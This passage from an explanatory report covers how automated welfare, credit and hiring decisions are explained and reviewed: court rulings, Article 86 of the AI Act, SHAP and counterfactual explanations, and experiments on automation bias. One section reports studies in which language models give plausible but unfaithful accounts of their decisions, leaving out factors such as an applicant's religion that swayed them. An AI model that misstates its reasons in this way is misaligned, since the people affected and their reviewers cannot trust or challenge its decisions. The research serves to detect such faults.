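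Auditors look for patterns across thousands of cases, so explanations of single decisions are of little use to them. They need the model, the data and permission to experiment. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent months negotiating with Rotterdam before obtaining the machine-learning model the city had used to score welfare recipients. With it, the journalists ran an experiment showing that the system systematically generated suspicion of vulnerable groups. A welfare recipient could not have learned this from her own file, even with a perfect explanation of her score. She also could not have learned from the journalists' results whether the city had her address right.

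### Courts on scores that nobody can check

Houston's school district used a private company's secret software to rate teachers by their pupils' test results, and could dismiss those who rated poorly. The teachers claimed this denied them due process, and in May 2017 a federal judge let the claim go to trial because they had no way to check whether their scores were right. The judge did not order the company to reveal its trade secrets, reasoning that a public employer should give up a secret method if it can't treat people fairly while using it. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

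The District Court of The Hague took a similar view of SyRI in February 2020. SyRI combined data from many government databases to flag people for possible benefit, tax and labour fraud. The state refused to disclose the risk model and did not tell people it had analysed their data. The court held that the law behind SyRI breached the right to private life because the system was not transparent or verifiable enough. The court also could not check whether the system discriminated against poor people or migrants, because the model was secret.

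Both cases concerned public bodies. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, later set a standard that also covers private companies. A mobile operator in Austria had refused a customer, identified as CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", sent her a score that suggested very good credit, and said that everything else was a trade secret. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the City of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling, saying the company had already told her what it had to.

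The Court of Justice held on 27 February 2025 that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision-making works and of its result. The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data. It therefore had to explain to CK why the score it sent her differed so much from the one that lost her the contract.

The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. An expert in the Austrian proceedings had thought that CK should get the mathematical formula and the value assigned to her on each factor. The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula alone nor a description of every step would meet the standard, because most people could not understand them. But a company is not excused from the duty to explain because its system is complicated. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK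 to what extent different personal data would have changed the result.

A company that relies on a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law denied access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court found this incompatible with the GDPR because the authority or court must weigh the interests case by case. This protects companies more than it might seem to, since a judge could read the formula and still allow CK only a summary.

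### Article 86 of the AI Act

The right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet* belongs to people subject to solely automated decisions, which since the SCHUFA ruling can include a score that someone else acts on. A person whose file a reviewer has properly considered may not have this right. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it covers decisions a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system, whether or not a person was also involved. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

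This would require the city to tell the woman refused housing benefit what the flag contributed to the decision. Replying that a clerk had made the decision would not be enough. It is less clear whether the "main elements" include the data behind the flag. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. If courts agree, a city would have to name the data, because people cannot challenge a wrong entry if they don't know it exists.

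Article 86 also gives no right where another EU law already provides one, and EU or national law can make exceptions. An article from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have little practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and is secondary to the GDPR.

Even the starting date of the Article 86 right is open to argument. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gave it as 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed parts of the Act, but the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not list Article 86 among them, so the right appears to have applied since that day. However, the postponed parts include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, which will not apply to benefits or credit until December 2027. A deployer could argue that until then no system is legally "high-risk" and there is nothing to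 explain. The recital on EUR-Lex that justifies the delay refers to missing technical standards and authorities that are not yet in place. Neither prevents a city from telling a claimant why it refused her, so the deployer's argument has some support in the wording but seems weak given the purpose of the delay.

### A score that people can check by hand

The surest way to explain a model is to use one that people can read. Suppose an office gives each claimant 3 points for each missed payment, 2 for each recent move and 4 if the file records cash income, and flags anyone with 12 or more. One claimant has missed two payments, has recently moved twice and has a cash income on file, so she scores 3 × 2 + 2 × 2 + 4 = 14 and the office flags her. But she has never had a cash income; someone entered it on the wrong file.

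The office could explain the flag by telling her what would have changed it:

| Change to her record | New score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| One fewer missed payment | 11 | No |
| One fewer move | 12 | Yes |
| No cash income | 10 | No |

"You would not have been flagged with one fewer missed payment" is true but useless to her, because she did miss the payments and can't change that. "You would not have been flagged if your file showed no cash income" is also true, and from it she would see at once that the file is wrong.

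The explanation about missed payments might satisfy the standard in *Dun & Bradstreet*, since it shows how different data would have changed the result. But the Court treated checking the data's accuracy as a separate part of the right of access, so the claimant could receive a lawful explanation and still have to ask for the data that would show her the mistake, which many people won't know to do. An office that wants to find its own errors should send the explanation with every entry that counted towards the score, including each entry's source and date.

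A readable formula can mislead too. The claimant may assume the office has evidence that people who move frequently are more likely to commit fraud, when the weight given to moves may only reflect whom past investigators chose to check. As with the benefit office's fraud model, counting moves may also put refugees at a disadvantage. And a formula stops being readable as it grows, because few people could keep several dozen factors in their heads.

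### Feature attributions and counterfactuals

When a model is too complex to read, an office can use software that explains individual outputs. A *feature attribution* assigns each input a share of responsibility for a result. One common method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs them through the model, and fits a simple formula to the results. Another, SHAP, starts from an average score and calculates how much each of the person's characteristics moved their score away from it, averaging over every order in which the characteristics could be added. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) explains that these methods build a simple model that predicts what the complex one does for similar cases. The simple model's predictions can be wrong.

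Attributions can also mislead even when they are calculated correctly, because they depend on whom the software compares the person with. Suppose claimants average one missed payment and 0.5 moves, and one in ten has a recorded cash income. The average score is then 4.4. The flagged claimant scores 9.6 points higher, and SHAP would attribute 3 of those points to missed payments, 3 to moves and 3.6, the largest share, to the false cash income entry.

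The list changes if we compare her with casual workers who are like the average claimant except that nine in ten have a cash income. Their average score is 7.6, and her extra 6.4 points divide into 3 for missed payments, 3 for moves and only 0.4 for cash income. A reviewer given this list would have little reason to check the entry that is wrong. Both lists describe the same model and the same woman correctly. A reviewer therefore needs to know the comparison group, and the deployer should choose it before seeing any results.

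*Counterfactual explanations*, like those in the table, describe a change that would have produced a different result. Software finds them by altering the person's data until the output flips. They suit the affected person because she doesn't have to understand the model, and they let a company keep its formula secret. However, a case usually has many counterfactuals, and somebody has to choose among them. Developers often program the software to look for the smallest change. In the example, removing a missed payment takes 3 points off the score and removing the cash income takes off 4, so choosing the smallest drop in points would produce the explanation that hides the mistake.

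A better rule for a benefits office would be to test each recorded fact that might be wrong and report every one that could have changed the result. The software should also leave out advice that nobody can follow, such as being ten years younger, unless the purpose is to show that age affected the outcome, which would be important evidence of discrimination.

### Reasons written by a language model

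Offices can also, and increasingly do, have a language model write the reasons. They may ask the model that made a recommendation to explain it, or ask a language model to explain another system's score. The second use is riskier than it looks, because the language model can invent a reason that sounds reasonable. Given the score of 14 and the claimant's file, it might write that her history "suggests financial instability", a judgment that the formula does not contain.

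*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) distinguishes *faithful* explanations, which reflect how a model reached its decision, from *plausible* ones, which sound reasonable to people but may not reflect that process. A model's explanation of its own recommendation may not be faithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the model generates its explanation through the same process as its prediction, without access to information about that process, and that both can change from one run to the next. An office should therefore save the reasons produced at the time of the decision, since asking again during an appeal may produce different ones.

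Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested whether models' explanations omit factors that influenced their decisions. They gave seven models pairs of job, loan and university applications that differed in one respect, such as a name or a sentence about religion, and looked for factors that changed decisions but that the models rarely cited. In hiring, these factors shifted acceptance rates by about 3 to 5 percentage points, mostly in favour of women and of applicants with names associated with Black people. On loans, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

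A reviewer would have found either of those loan explanations sensible. Only someone who saw both could tell that the debts had not determined the decision. The effects are small on average, though a shift of 3.7 points still changes the number of approvals by 37 per thousand applicants. The models also date from 2025, and in many other cases their explanations did include the factor that influenced their decisions.

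Mayne and colleagues defend models' explanations with a different test. If an explanation is faithful, it should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They had 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other models then predicted each one's answer for a slightly different patient, with and without reading its explanation. They measured the improvement as a share of what was possible:

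gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80 to 84 percent, for example, the gain is 4 of a possible 20 points, or 20 percent. The models' explanations produced gains of 11 to 37 percent. They also helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about its own decision-making that outsiders lack.

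But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations misled all five predictors, including around 7 percent for the leading models. In one case GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men, explaining that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, so that driving on would kill four women, it swerved into the men. If the 7 percent rate carried over to benefits letters, 700 in every 10,000 would mislead their readers.

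The two studies are compatible. An explanation can help people predict most decisions and still omit a factor that matters in a few, and that factor may be the important one for human rights. Mayne and colleagues offer some reassurance, because in a task about predicting people's income, misleading explanations were associated more with education and occupation than with sex or race. This result comes from one task, so an office would have to test its own.

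Larger models may be better at explaining their own outputs. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), researchers asked models to edit a text so that their own prediction about it would change. Each doubling of a model's size was associated with a 12-point rise in the success rate. Yet Mayne and colleagues found no clear benefit from size among companies' proprietary models, so an office can't assume that the newest one explains itself faithfully. There is also no agreed way to check whether an explanation is faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open problem because researchers can measure it only indirectly, and their conclusions vary between tasks and models.

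A model's factual claims are easier to check than the reasons behind its recommendation. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small open models choose among possible answers to quiz questions and state what was missing from one they had rejected. About 32 percent of the specific complaints were false because the supposedly missing fact was in the text. The equivalent in a benefits office would be a letter stating that a claimant sent no payslips when they are in her file. A reviewer can catch this error by opening the file, and the office can make the check easier by requiring the model to link every factual statement to a document. The office can also test which facts affect the recommendation by changing those the model cites and some it doesn't.

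### Human reasons are opaque too

Officials don't always know why they made a decision either. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the right. They said they chose it for its quality, and almost all denied that its position had influenced them. Similarly, a clerk who cites "inconsistencies" when refusing a claim may have been reacting to the claimant's accent. It can seem unfair to hold software to a higher standard, especially since researchers can test software on a thousand pairs of files but can't do that with a clerk.

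This is a good argument against treating a human's reasons as proof of what caused a decision. But the law mostly requires officials to give grounds that would justify the decision and that other people can check. If the clerk writes that the claimant failed to declare a wage in March, a tribunal can look at the March payslips. If they show no wage, the refusal fails, whatever the clerk was thinking. A machine's output can meet the same requirement if the deployer gives such grounds. "Your profile resembles those of past fraudsters" does not meet the requirement, because no document would refute it.

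Unstated causes also matter, because a decision with adequate grounds on paper can still discriminate. Offices should look for them in the same way whether a clerk or software made the decision, by comparing how each treats matched files. Software is easier to test, but this helps only if the deployer allows testing.

### Whether readable models cost accuracy

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on data in well-defined categories, such as age or number of missed payments. She was disputing a claim suppliers often make, that a model simple enough to read would make more mistakes. For serious decisions based on such data, she recommended that deployers use a readable model instead of trying to explain an unreadable one afterwards. In 2018, for example, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid had found that a formula using only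 a defendant's age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that could draw on 137 pieces of information.

Rudin's argument is weaker for photographs, speech and long documents, where complex models perform far better than any readable formula. Disability benefit claims, for instance, contain doctors' letters. An office may be able to have a language model extract the dates and diagnoses from these letters, then apply a readable rule to the extracted details. A reviewer can compare those details with the letters.

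Even when a complex model is more accurate, the office still has to count the errors that remain after people have had a chance to correct them. Suppose a complex model wrongly flags 9,000 people out of a million and a readable one wrongly flags 10,000. If clear reasons let reviewers and claimants correct 30 percent of the readable model's mistakes, but they can correct only 10 percent of the complex model's, the readable model leaves 7,000 people with a wrong result and the complex one leaves 8,100. These figures are invented, and in practice the correction rates might be closer together, partly because an explanation can also make a reviewer trust a wrong flag more. An office can measure these correction rates before it buys a model by giving experienced staff the same old cases with each model's output and counting the mistakes they find.

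## How automation bias changes what reviewers decide

A reviewer can have the whole file, a readable explanation and the authority to disagree, and still follow a wrong flag. Suppose a reviewer at the benefit office opens a claim that the fraud model has marked "high risk", and the claimant's bank statement shows a deposit of €600. The reviewer might otherwise have guessed that a relative had lent her the money, and asked her about it, but the flag makes the deposit look like an undeclared wage.

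### How a flag changes the way people read a file

The most obvious effect of a flag is that reviewers check less. For example, a reviewer might skip the payslips because the model has already compared the claim with tax and address records. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) connect this with a general tendency to save mental effort. The habit is hard to break because it is sensible when the model is right.

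Another effect is *anchoring*, in which a person's answer shifts towards the first answer they see. A reviewer who would have put the chance of fraud at 20 percent might say 50 percent after seeing the model's estimate of 80 percent, even if she reads every page of the case file.

The flag can also lead the reviewer to discount evidence against it. If the claimant sends a letter from her employer confirming that she stopped work in March, the reviewer may wonder whether the letter is genuine. She would probably not have wondered if the file had no flag.

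Finally, when several people share responsibility, each may leave the checking to the others. The reviewer assumes that the developer tested the model, the developer assumes that a reviewer will catch its mistakes, and the manager relies on both. This is plausible, but the experiments below provide little evidence about it because their participants decided alone.

These effects need different responses. More time may help a reviewer who skips the payslips, but it may not help one who reads them all and takes each as further evidence of fraud.

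### Commission and omission errors

A *commission error* happens when someone follows wrong advice from a machine, such as refusing an honest claim because the model flagged it. An *omission error* happens when someone misses a problem because the machine did not point it out. For example, software meant to alert reviewers when a claimant qualifies for a disability supplement might miss an eligible claimant. If the reviewer sees no alert and does not check eligibility herself, the claimant goes without the supplement.

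Omission errors are harder to find because a person who never received a supplement may not know that it exists. When the office refuses a claim, the claimant at least knows that something has happened.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick showed both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Their participants performed a simulated flight task, some with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, and some without. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. When it failed to announce an event, participants using it were more likely to miss the event than those without it. Some also followed its recommendations even when these contradicted their training and fully accurate instruments on the same display.

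In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked online participants to predict whether criminal defendants would break the conditions of their pretrial release, with or without a risk score. Participants who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they could not judge well their own accuracy or the score's. Seeing the score also led them to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants.

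Since then, researchers have tested more professionals, compared advice from machines with advice from people, and looked more closely at the opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, which is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

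### Telling bias from sensible reliance

Suppose a model decides 90 of every 100 claims correctly, and a reviewer working alone decides 80 correctly. If she always follows the model, she repeats all of its mistakes, but she makes 10 mistakes instead of 20. It would be odd to call this a bias, because the claimants as a group are better off than if she had ignored the model.

A reviewer relies too heavily on the model when she accepts a flag that evidence available to her would have shown to be wrong. If reviewers always copy the model's answers, the decisions are automated, however accurate they are.

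To separate the two, researchers record what a person thinks before seeing the machine's answer, show the answer, and record the final decision.

| First judgement | Machine's advice | Final decision | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the machine's answer | Automation bias (a commission error) |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own answer | Correct rejection |
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the machine's answer | Useful reliance |
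| Wrong | Right | Keeps own answer | Rejection of good advice |

The measured rate of automation bias depends heavily on the denominator. Suppose reviewers decide 1,000 files and the model is wrong about 100 of them. The reviewers' first judgement is right in 80 of those 100, but in 40 they switch to the model's wrong answer. That is 4 percent of all files, 40 percent of the files with wrong advice, and 50 percent of the model's mistakes that the reviewers could have corrected. Published studies often lead with the first figure, although the last should matter most to a claimant whom the model has wrongly flagged.

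When the judgement is a number, researchers can measure how far it moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (machine's estimate − first estimate)

The reviewer who moved from 20 percent to 50 percent after seeing the model's estimate of 80 percent gave its advice a weight of 30/60, or 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it completely. A weight of 0.5 can be rational if the two estimates are independent and about equally good. A weight that stays high when the advice is poor is a bad sign.

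### Pathologists who changed their minds

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used both measures on 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this estimate because some genetic tests are unreliable when a sample contains too few tumour cells. Two weeks later, the experts estimated the same images again with an AI system's prediction on the screen. The predictions were very accurate on about half the images and contained substantial errors on the rest. In each round, the experts had ten seconds per image for half the images and no time limit for the others.

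The AI reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one.

But the researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25 percent, the threshold for one common test. In 67 of the 560 AI-aided judgements, an expert crossed that threshold to agree with the AI. Twenty-nine of these changes corrected a mistake, and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. The researchers report an automation bias rate of about 7 percent, which is 38 divided by all 560 judgements. The experts could make this error only when they had started out right and the AI was wrong, so the rate among those cases was higher. The researchers cite an older review of medical studies that found rates of 6 to 11 percent.

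The experts gave the AI's prediction almost as much weight as their own earlier estimate (0.44 against 0.55 in a statistical model). They gave poor predictions less weight than good ones but did not manage to ignore the poor ones.

The experiment's main weakness is that no group estimated the images twice without AI. Pathologists vary a good deal on this task, so some of the 38 changes might have happened anyway. The experiment also covered only one task, with 28 people from an existing professional network. Still, it shows how a tool can improve average accuracy while introducing new mistakes, which an office that looked only at the average would not notice.

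### Cadets, civilians and enemy aircraft

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 young, university-educated members of the public in nine countries. Each person had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, which might be wrong, from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

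In the easier rounds with advice from an algorithm, cadets switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 3.9 percent of trials, and members of the public did so in 9.0 percent. These figures include trials in which the advice was correct. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and trust in AI, the rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public.

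Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the gap, though they say they can't prove it. Timing could also explain it, since the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. Another possible explanation is skill. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice questions right, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill is probably not the whole explanation.

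The cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 percent of trials) than when testing was still in progress (4.6 percent). The public hardly distinguished between the two. Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst made little difference to either group. The public switched in 12.1 percent of trials with an algorithm and 11.1 percent with a human, and the cadets switched in 6.5 and 6.1 percent respectively. At least some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice.

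The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice from the algorithm in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent, and concludes that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. The paper's trial counts cast doubt on this. The 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds, 1,180 in all, and about four in nine came with AI advice. That makes roughly 520 trials, and the analysis covers 516, so it seems to include trials in which the cadet and the algorithm agreed from the start. A cadet who was right, received correct advice and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected it. If so, the true rate of rejection was far lower. The figures for automation bias are unaffected because they count only people who switched.

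### Choosing job applicants from a biased list

In hiring, the danger is often a pattern of recommendations, none of which need look wrong on its own. For *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited 575 people in the United States through an online panel to choose applicants for interview, and could use the data from 528 of them. Each list contained five men. Two white men and two men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic) had similarly good work histories, and the fifth man was plainly unqualified. Participants had four minutes to pick three. Anyone who avoided the unqualified man had to pick two men from one group and one from the other, and the researchers counted how often white men were the majority.

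For well-paid jobs, participants without AI advice chose a white majority 49 percent of the time. This rose to 90 percent when a simulated AI system recommended only the white men, and fell to 9 percent when it recommended only the other two candidates. When a less extreme system favoured white men about three-quarters of the time, participants favoured them about as often.

The 90 percent figure is easy to misread because a white majority meant two places out of three. White men's share of the interview places rose from about 50 percent to about 63 percent. That is still a large effect, because the design allowed a maximum of 67 percent.

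Participants who called the AI's recommendations poor were still influenced by them. When the AI favoured the other group, their chance of choosing a white majority for a well-paid job dropped by about 45 percentage points.

Advice probably had close to its maximum influence in this experiment. The four suitable men were almost equally good, so the recommendation worked as a tie-breaker, and following it did not lower the quality of the candidates chosen. Each participant also saw only four lists. Someone who sees one list on which the AI recommends two white men has little reason to suspect discrimination, and the same is true of a recruiter handling a single vacancy. But the participants were not mainly professional recruiters, the applicants were all men, and nobody's job depended on the result. After the researchers removed careless answers and trials affected by an error in the recommendations,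 1,526 scenarios remained.

### Recruiters and bankers who mostly ignored the advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, and got a very different result (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. They measured how well each applicant worked by counting the sums they could do in five minutes. They measured how far a lender could trust each applicant by giving them a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and letting them decide how much to pay back. Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, knowing the applicants' gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The researchers paid each professional according to how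 one of their chosen applicants had performed.

About a third of the professionals received no AI advice. Another third received advice from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The rest received advice from a "fair" model that didn't use gender or nationality. The researchers told both groups with AI advice which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

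Even when the AI strongly recommended one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. They followed the fair model no more often than the discriminatory one. They would have done better by following the advice. Bankers with the generic model recovered about 110 units on each loan of 100, but would have recovered about 120 by following it. Recruiters with the same model hired people who did 60 sums on average, while the people it recommended did 65. With or without AI, the professionals did no better than random selection. The models' advantage may be overstated because the researchers developed and tested them on the same 528 applicants.

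An earlier conference paper on the same experiment, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, concludes that the professionals showed algorithm aversion and not automation bias. Yet the discriminatory model still changed who got the jobs and loans. Professionals without AI had tended to favour women. With the generic model, that preference shrank, and among male professionals it turned into a preference for men. The model also made professionals less likely to choose Italians, and this effect was larger among the Italian professionals. (The report's summary puts the gender result more strongly, as a new bias against women overall.)

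These findings are compatible because a small but consistent influence adds up over many decisions. If a bank makes 100,000 such decisions a year and its software shifts the probability of a given outcome by five percentage points in each, about 5,000 people get a different result, even though each banker could truthfully say that they usually disregard the software.

The two public summaries of this research could give readers opposite impressions. EU Policy Lab (2024), the unit that ran the project, wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports as its main finding that people were just as likely to follow advice whether or not the AI was fair. Both statements are true, but someone who read only the later one might think reviewers usually did what the AI advised.

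Several differences could explain why Wilson's participants followed the AI so closely when the European professionals did not. The professionals had money at stake and had just written down which kinds of applicant they preferred. They worked from six facts in a small table, which takes little effort, while Wilson's participants had four minutes to read five work histories. Professional experience may also have mattered. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time in the same experiment, so it would be rash to conclude that professionals in general resist bad advice.

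### Following advice that fits a stereotype

A person can also follow a machine's advice selectively, accepting it more readily because it matches a stereotype about a group. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) call this *selective adherence* in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more than the same prediction from a human expert. The second, with 904 participants, repeated that result and found selective adherence whether the advice came from the algorithm or the human expert.

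The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find selective adherence, although other writers sometimes cite it as evidence that officials show it too. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran the experiment shortly after the childcare benefits scandal became national news, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials unusually alert to discrimination. That may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results. The civil servants may simply have been less prone to selective adherence than the public.

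There is better evidence that officials follow advice when it agrees with what they already think. In *'Just Like I Thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested a mock predictive policing system on Dutch police officers. The officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition, and explanations did not affect their trust.

Other results count against selective adherence as a general rule. Wilson's participants followed recommendations that went against racial stereotypes about as closely as ones that reinforced them, and tests of their unconscious associations did not predict their choices. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals favoured the kinds of applicant they had said they preferred, but they did so to the same extent with and without AI. German professionals using the fair model were still biased against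 Italians.

Selective adherence therefore seems to happen in some settings that researchers can't yet predict. An agency should check for it because its effects are serious where it occurs.

### Why over-reliance and aversion can harm the same group

If reviewers trust the machine's findings against refugees but doubt its findings in their favor, mistakes from too much trust and too little trust don't cancel out, because both harm refugees.

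Suppose a benefit office reviews 1,000 honest claims from refugees and 1,000 from other people. The model wrongly flags 100 claims in each group. The reviewers read every file and cancel 60 of the wrong flags against other claimants, but only 30 of those against refugees. They also refuse some honest people the model had cleared, including 1 percent of the 900 other claimants and 2 percent of the 900 refugees.

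| | Wrong flags that reviewers followed | Correct clearances that reviewers rejected | Honest people refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refugees | 70 | 18 | 88 |
| Other claimants | 40 | 9 | 49 |

The model made the same number of mistakes about each group, yet refugees were almost twice as likely to lose their benefits. Over-reliance on the model caused some of those refusals, and aversion to it caused the others. This would not show in an average. Overall, the reviewers cancelled 90 of the 200 wrong flags, or 45 percent, which might look like healthy independence.

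For the same reason, a fair model does not guarantee fair decisions, and telling reviewers to trust the machine less can backfire. If reviewers become more sceptical only of its clearances, refugees do worse.

### What makes the bias stronger or weaker

Time pressure seems to increase reliance on AI, at least on some tasks. The pathologists gave the AI's prediction an average weight of 0.48 without a time limit and 0.54 with one. They switched from right to wrong in 19 cases under each condition, but their mistakes in those cases were larger under time pressure, at about 28 percentage points from the truth on average, compared with 19 without the limit. With so few cases, that difference is only suggestive. Rosbach and colleagues cite other experiments in which people under time pressure relied on automation less. They also acknowledge that an on-screen countdown is a poor substitute for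 the pressure of a real backlog.

A heavy workload probably matters because it makes checking harder. Romeo and Conti cite earlier reviews in which people trusted a machine more when its output was harder to verify, even if they had only one task. A reviewer can check a flag for a wrong address in seconds, but checking a flag for living with a partner might take a week of phone calls. The same reviewer may therefore check the address carefully but accept the second flag too readily.

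Experienced people usually rely on the machine less. Among the pathologists, each step up in experience (from under 5 years to 5–10, and so on) was associated with a drop of 0.06 in the weight of advice. This protects them against bad advice but also means they make less use of good advice, so experience does not necessarily make someone good at judging when to rely on a machine.

Pathologists who had been confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI, while those who felt confident when using it relied on it more. The second result may mean that reassurance from the AI makes people careless, or only that people feel more confident when they have just agreed with someone. Either way, a reviewer's confidence in an AI-assisted decision is weak evidence that the reviewer checked it.

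An office also cannot rely on what reviewers say about their own habits. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, people who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. Participants also rated the discriminatory model as no less fair than the fair one, even though the researchers had told them which one they were using.

An accurate model can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier work in which people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. If a model is wrong once in 500 files, a reviewer may go weeks without seeing a mistake, and will probably have stopped looking by the time one appears. Such a model harms fewer people overall, but human review protects each of them less, so an office should not rely on that review to justify accepting a severe harm.

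Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations often make an AI system more acceptable to its users without making decisions more accurate. They also conclude that explanations that are too technical or too simple can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced people who know little about AI. They see more promise in getting users to verify the output themselves, which depends on how an office arranges its reviews.

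Romeo and Conti's review covers 19,774 participants, but it can't show how common over-reliance is. They searched for studies of automation bias, over-reliance and cognitive bias, so they were more likely to find experiments designed to detect too much trust than too little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists automation bias among the risks to human autonomy but describes the evidence as early.

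### From the laboratory to the benefit office

No experiment described here followed officials through months of real cases, and several features of real work could make automation bias stronger than in the laboratory. In the aircraft experiment, about half of the recommendations were wrong, so participants had frequent reminders to be careful. Most software offices would buy is right far more often. A reviewer also gets tired, sees similar files every day, and may need a manager's signature to disagree. She rarely learns whether she was right. If she refuses an honest claimant who then gives up, the office's records won't show the mistake. Professionals whom the Joint Research Centre interviewed complained about this lack of feedback, and said they would generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair.

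Other features of officials' work could weaken automation bias. Officials know the rules and can telephone the claimant, which no participant in these experiments could do. Some will have to defend their decision before a tribunal. In an agency that has been through a scandal, they may distrust the software so much that they reject good advice.

The systems in these recent experiments were also simpler, and none was a language model that writes a fluent argument for its recommendation and answers objections. Such a model might help a reviewer find the document that proves its recommendation wrong, or it might persuade her to drop a correct doubt. Results from experiments that displayed grades and percentages are weak evidence about which will happen more often.

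These studies are better evidence that automation bias occurs in other settings than of how large it is there. Pathologists, cadets and members of the public all sometimes gave up a correct answer for a machine's wrong one, so it would be surprising if benefit officials never did. But multiplying an office's caseload by the 4, 7 or 9 percent found in these studies would not give a reliable estimate, because those figures depend on how often the machine was wrong, how hard the task was and which denominator the researchers used.

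Agency records rarely show whether a computer's output changed a reviewer's mind. Michigan's staff took part in thousands of fraud findings that the state later overturned. Nobody had recorded what they thought before they saw the computer's fraud flags, so automation bias is a plausible explanation but not an established one. Some may have had doubts and dropped them. Others may have had no doubts because they used the same faulty wage averages as the computer, and some may never have opened the file.

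## Arranging human review so that it can change decisions

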